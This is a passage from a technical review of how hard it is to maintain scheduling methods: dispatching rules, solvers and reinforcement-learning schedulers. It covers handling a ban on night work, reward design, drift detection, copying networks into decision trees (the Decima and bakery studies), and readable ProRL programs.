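With a learned scheduler, the engineer can use the rule's new condition as an action mask, so the network can't start a job that would run past 22:00. The schedule then obeys the new hours, but a network that learned to put short jobs first will produce the same three-day schedule as SPT. To train it for the new hours, the engineer has to add them to the simulator, give the network the time left before closing as an input, and check that the reward counts idle nights. After retraining, the engineer compares the new network with the old one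 on past orders. Retraining isn't always necessary. In the simulated module factory, an existing network handled curing times on the largest orders once it received the true ready times.

All three methods need a check for jobs longer than 16 hours. The amended rule and the masked network would leave a 17-hour job waiting forever, while a solver that must schedule every job would report that no schedule exists.

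When a system combines a network with a solver, the maintenance work depends on which one controls the schedule. In a solver-led system, the engineer adds the ban to the solver, which can overwrite the network's outdated suggestions. In a system with shared control, the network might assign jobs to days permanently and leave only the timing to the solver. If it puts the jobs of 3, 5 and 6 hours on the first day, the schedule will need a third day however the solver times the jobs. In a model-led system, the network makes every choice, so the engineer has to use the mask or retrain the network.

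Liu and colleagues propose that giving a network more control should help when the main limit is how quickly schedules can be built and the structure of the problem is stable, while leaving choices open for a solver should become more valuable as constraints and objectives change more often. The night-work example fits this proposal, but its five invented jobs aren't enough to test it, and none of the comparisons in the review varied both the type of system and the type of change.

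### Other maintenance tasks

The table compares the remaining tasks. Its entries follow from how each method works rather than from records of staff time.

| Task | Dispatching rule | Search-based solver | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the objective | Write and test a new score | Replace the objective function and recheck running time | Design a new reward and retrain, unless the objective is an input |
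| Trace a bad decision | Recalculate the scores | Check the constraints and whether time ran out | Reproduce the input and test how the output changes |
| Detect drift | Compare results with those at calibration | Compare assumed and actual durations | Compare results and inputs with those in training |
| Refit to new data | Reset a few parameters | Update durations and perhaps search settings | Retrain and test the new network |
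| Keep a model of the operation accurate | Mainly for calibration | For every schedule | For every retraining in simulation |
| Hand over to new staff | Explain the formula and its exceptions | Explain the model and solver settings | Explain the network, training code, data and simulator |

Changing a learned scheduler's objective is harder than it looks, because a plausible reward can train the wrong behaviour. In *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, Li, Lan and Papka (2024) trained networks to minimise average slowdown on a supercomputer. One reward penalised every job in the system by its slowdown so far, (w + t)/t, where w is the waiting time and t the running time. Another used DeepRM's penalty of 1/t.

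Suppose a 4-hour job has waited 8 hours and a 2-hour job has waited 1 hour. With the slowdown reward, their penalties are 3 and 1.5, so the network learns to clear the older job first, much as first come, first served does. With DeepRM's reward, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.5, so it learns to clear the shorter job first. Average waiting time and slowdown were up to 66% lower with DeepRM's reward, but the network with the slowdown reward also had waiting time as an extra input, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

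Drift is hard to detect from results alone, since a longer queue may just mean more work. An operator can replay recent jobs in a simulator under both the network and a fixed rule. If the network beat the rule by 10% on March's jobs but by only 2% on September's, it has probably become less suited to the work. If both got worse by the same amount, the jobs are probably harder.

Such a replay is only as accurate as the simulator. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) describes training on a simulator of a chip factory with more than a thousand pieces of equipment. When the factory replaces a machine or introduces a product, somebody has to update the simulator before the next retraining. This adds little work if planners already keep the simulator up to date for other purposes. A solver's model also has to be updated with new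 durations and constraints, while a rule such as first in, first out uses only the current queue.

Retraining also produces a different network each time unless engineers fix every random choice. The networks can differ widely in quality, as they did in the autoscaling benchmark, so an operator has to test each new network before using it and keep the old one in case the new one does worse.

Liu and colleagues examined five systems in regular use, and for at least four of them the sources don't identify who has the authority to update the system over its lifetime. A new employee needs to know this for any scheduling method, but a learned scheduler may depend on three groups if different people maintain the data, the simulator and the training code.

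### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a job needs less than two hours, that ends in an action or a score. Several researchers have tried to make learned schedulers easier to debug by training a tree to copy the network. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The network runs the simulated operation while a program records each situation and the network's output.
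2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree runs the operation, and its mistakes lead to situations that are missing from the records.
4. The program adds the new situations to the records, along with the network's output for each, and returns to step 2.

For example, a network may never let more than five jobs queue up, so the first tree has no examples of longer queues. If a poor choice by the tree leaves eight jobs waiting, the network's output for that queue becomes a new example. But a queue of eight may also be outside the network's training distribution, in which case the tree copies a poor decision.

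Li and colleagues repeated the loop five times, using 10,000 jobs from each of two supercomputer logs, and tested the trees on another 2,500 jobs from each. Compared with the networks, trees with 10 or 12 levels of questions increased average waiting time and slowdown by at most 3% on one log and 5% on the other. A 10-level tree chose a job in about 0.3 milliseconds, while the network took about 20.

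A tree with 10 levels can have up to 1,024 leaves, too many to take in at a glance. The researchers made their trees smaller by leaving out situations with three or fewer waiting jobs, where the choice matters less. This reduced tree size by up to 34% on one log and 48% on the other, with a performance loss of at most 2%. Their published diagrams still show only the top two levels. Those levels were enough to show that one network had learned from the slowdown reward to favour long waits, but they wouldn't explain an individual odd decision further down the tree.

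With the better reward, the tree mostly favoured jobs with short requested running times. It beat first come, first served with backfilling by up to 70% on one log and 36% on the other, but that was the only hand-written rule in the comparison. The study didn't include shortest job first, a one-line rule that might have done nearly as well as the tree. The test jobs came from the same two logs as the training jobs, so the study didn't test the trees under a deliberate distribution shift.

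### Repairing a tree copied from Decima

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, used a decision tree to copy Decima's choice of stages. The tree compares two stages that are ready to run, using ten features such as remaining work and idle executors. The scheduler repeats these comparisons and starts the stage that wins most often. On new jobs, the tree's choice matched Decima's for 94% of the pairs.

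On batches of 20 database jobs, the tree scheduler averaged 191.9 seconds per job, compared with 198.9 for Decima. The improvement came from replacing Decima's learned limits on executors with a simple rule that gives each job an equal share, not from the tree. When the researchers restored Decima's limits, jobs took significantly longer.

They then tried to fix the learned schedulers' poor performance on ten cases. They ran a fair scheduler, which divides executors equally among jobs, and added its decisions to the tree's training data. They trained Decima further on the same cases. The table averages the published results over the ten cases.

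| Scheduler | Mean job completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Decima | 21.0 |
| Decima after further training | 20.8 |
| Tree before repair, up to 1,000 endpoints | 19.1 |
| Repaired tree, up to 50 endpoints | 17.5 |
| Repaired tree, up to 100 endpoints | 17.2 |
| Repaired tree, up to 1,000 endpoints | 17.3 |
| Fair scheduler | 17.1 |

The repair worked on the tree but barely changed Decima. It did little harm on ordinary batches, where the average rose from 191.9 to 194.2 seconds. For these cases, a tree with 50 endpoints did almost as well as one with 1,000.

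However, the tree had good decisions to copy, while Decima apparently had to find them by trial and error. Training Decima to imitate the fair scheduler would have been a closer comparison. The researchers also tested the repairs on the same cases they had used to make them, so the results don't show whether the tree would handle similar new cases better. On average, the repaired trees did no better than the fair scheduler, which needed no repair.

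Hu and colleagues also tested a tree outside its training distribution. They trained it on jobs from TPC-H, a standard set of database queries, and ran it on ten jobs from Alibaba's production log. Its average completion time was 6.5% lower than the fair scheduler's and 8.7% lower than Decima's. It also did slightly better than a tree trained on Alibaba's own jobs, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the TPC-H jobs. Ten jobs are too few to show that the trees transfer reliably, and the equal division of executors may again explain part of the advantage over Decima.

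### Trees for a simulated bakery

*Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments* (Körner, Pasterk and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a small logistics problem, a simulated bakery that makes three products on shared machines. Every few minutes, a deep Q-network decides which product to start, if any, based on the time, stock levels and work in progress.

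Some decisions matter more than others, so the researchers gave each recorded situation s the weight

w(s) = max_a q(s, a) − min_a q(s, a)

where q(s, a) is the network's estimate of future reward after action a. If the possible actions have estimates of 10, 9 and 2, the weight is 8. If the estimates are 10, 9.8 and 9.7, the weight is only 0.3, and the tree can get that decision wrong at little cost. After fitting the tree, the researchers pruned it by merging branches that made little difference.

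| Scenario | Pruned tree | Mean reward ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A: 5-hour day | 11 levels, 62 actions | 45.74 ± 4.75 |
| B: 14-hour day, products lose value with age | 11 levels, 48 conditions | 80.05 ± 5.48 |
| C: as B, but with different demand | 3 conditions, 3 actions | 138.04 ± 12.43 |

The pruned trees matched the networks and beat the expert rules over 1,000 simulated runs. Körner and colleagues wrote those rules themselves to imitate an expert, and they acknowledge that more work could improve the rules. The result shows that extracted trees can beat rules with a modest amount of hand-tuning, but not that they can beat an experienced baker.

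The trees are also closely tied to their scenarios. For scenario C, where demand differed from B, the researchers trained a new network, and the resulting tree had 3 conditions instead of B's 48. They didn't run B's tree in scenario C, so they didn't measure how well it handled the new demand. Some conditions in the larger trees depend on the time of day, so a tree with such conditions could schedule baking too early if the morning rush came an hour later.

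Retraining on slightly different data can produce a very different tree, as the researchers point out. An employee who has learned to read one version may have to start again with the next, even if the two make nearly the same decisions.

### Learning readable programs directly

Other researchers design schedulers to be readable from the start. In *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), a network chooses among named dispatching rules, and a live diagram shows how jobs move through the shop. An engineer investigating a bad decision can immediately see which rule was in force and check what it did, but the reason the network chose that rule is still hidden in its parameters.

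In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) present ProRL, which learns a short if-else program instead of a neural network. The program switches between five dispatching rules. A search tries different program structures, and a statistical optimiser sets the numbers in each one. They report that ProRL produces better schedules than dispatching rules and neural networks do on job-shop benchmarks, even with only 100 practice runs. If that holds in a real factory, refitting the program after a change would take little training.

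One of their programs starts with this test:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

LD describes how evenly work is spread across machines, AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations available, and JD and ST describe how evenly remaining work is spread across jobs. If the result is positive, the program uses the most-work-remaining rule. Otherwise, it uses a second test to choose between the least-operations-remaining rule and SPT.

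With every input at 0.5, the result is 0.235, so the program uses the most-work-remaining rule. If ST rises to 0.7, the result falls to −0.133 and the second test selects the least-operations-remaining rule. An engineer can trace this calculation exactly, which helps with debugging. But it is hard to explain why ST should have a weight of −1.84, or to say what else would change if somebody edited it. The ban on night work would also require a new input for the time left before closing, and the optimiser would have to set the weights again.

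### Exceptions and recalibration in rules

Hand-written rules need maintenance too. The expert rules for the simulated bakery began with a minimum stock for each product. These rules couldn't meet peak demand, so the researchers raised the minimum by two items early in the day. They also suggest adding each product's profit to the rules. Patterson-UTI's experts had to keep adjusting the thresholds of their generator rule. An autoscaler's 70% target may also become unsuitable when traffic changes.

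Google gave ease of debugging as one reason for preferring a short formula to deep RL, but that advantage shrinks as staff add special cases. Ten independent yes-or-no exceptions, for example, can combine in 1,024 ways.

Two sensible exceptions can also conflict. Suppose one forbids work after 22:00 and another forbids leaving an urgent order overnight. If a 3-hour urgent order arrives at 21:00, the rule will break one of them, depending on which condition the program checks first, and won't report the conflict. A solver given both as strict constraints would report a contradiction. An engineer can correct the rule in a minute, but must first find out why each exception is there and which one the factory is willing to break.
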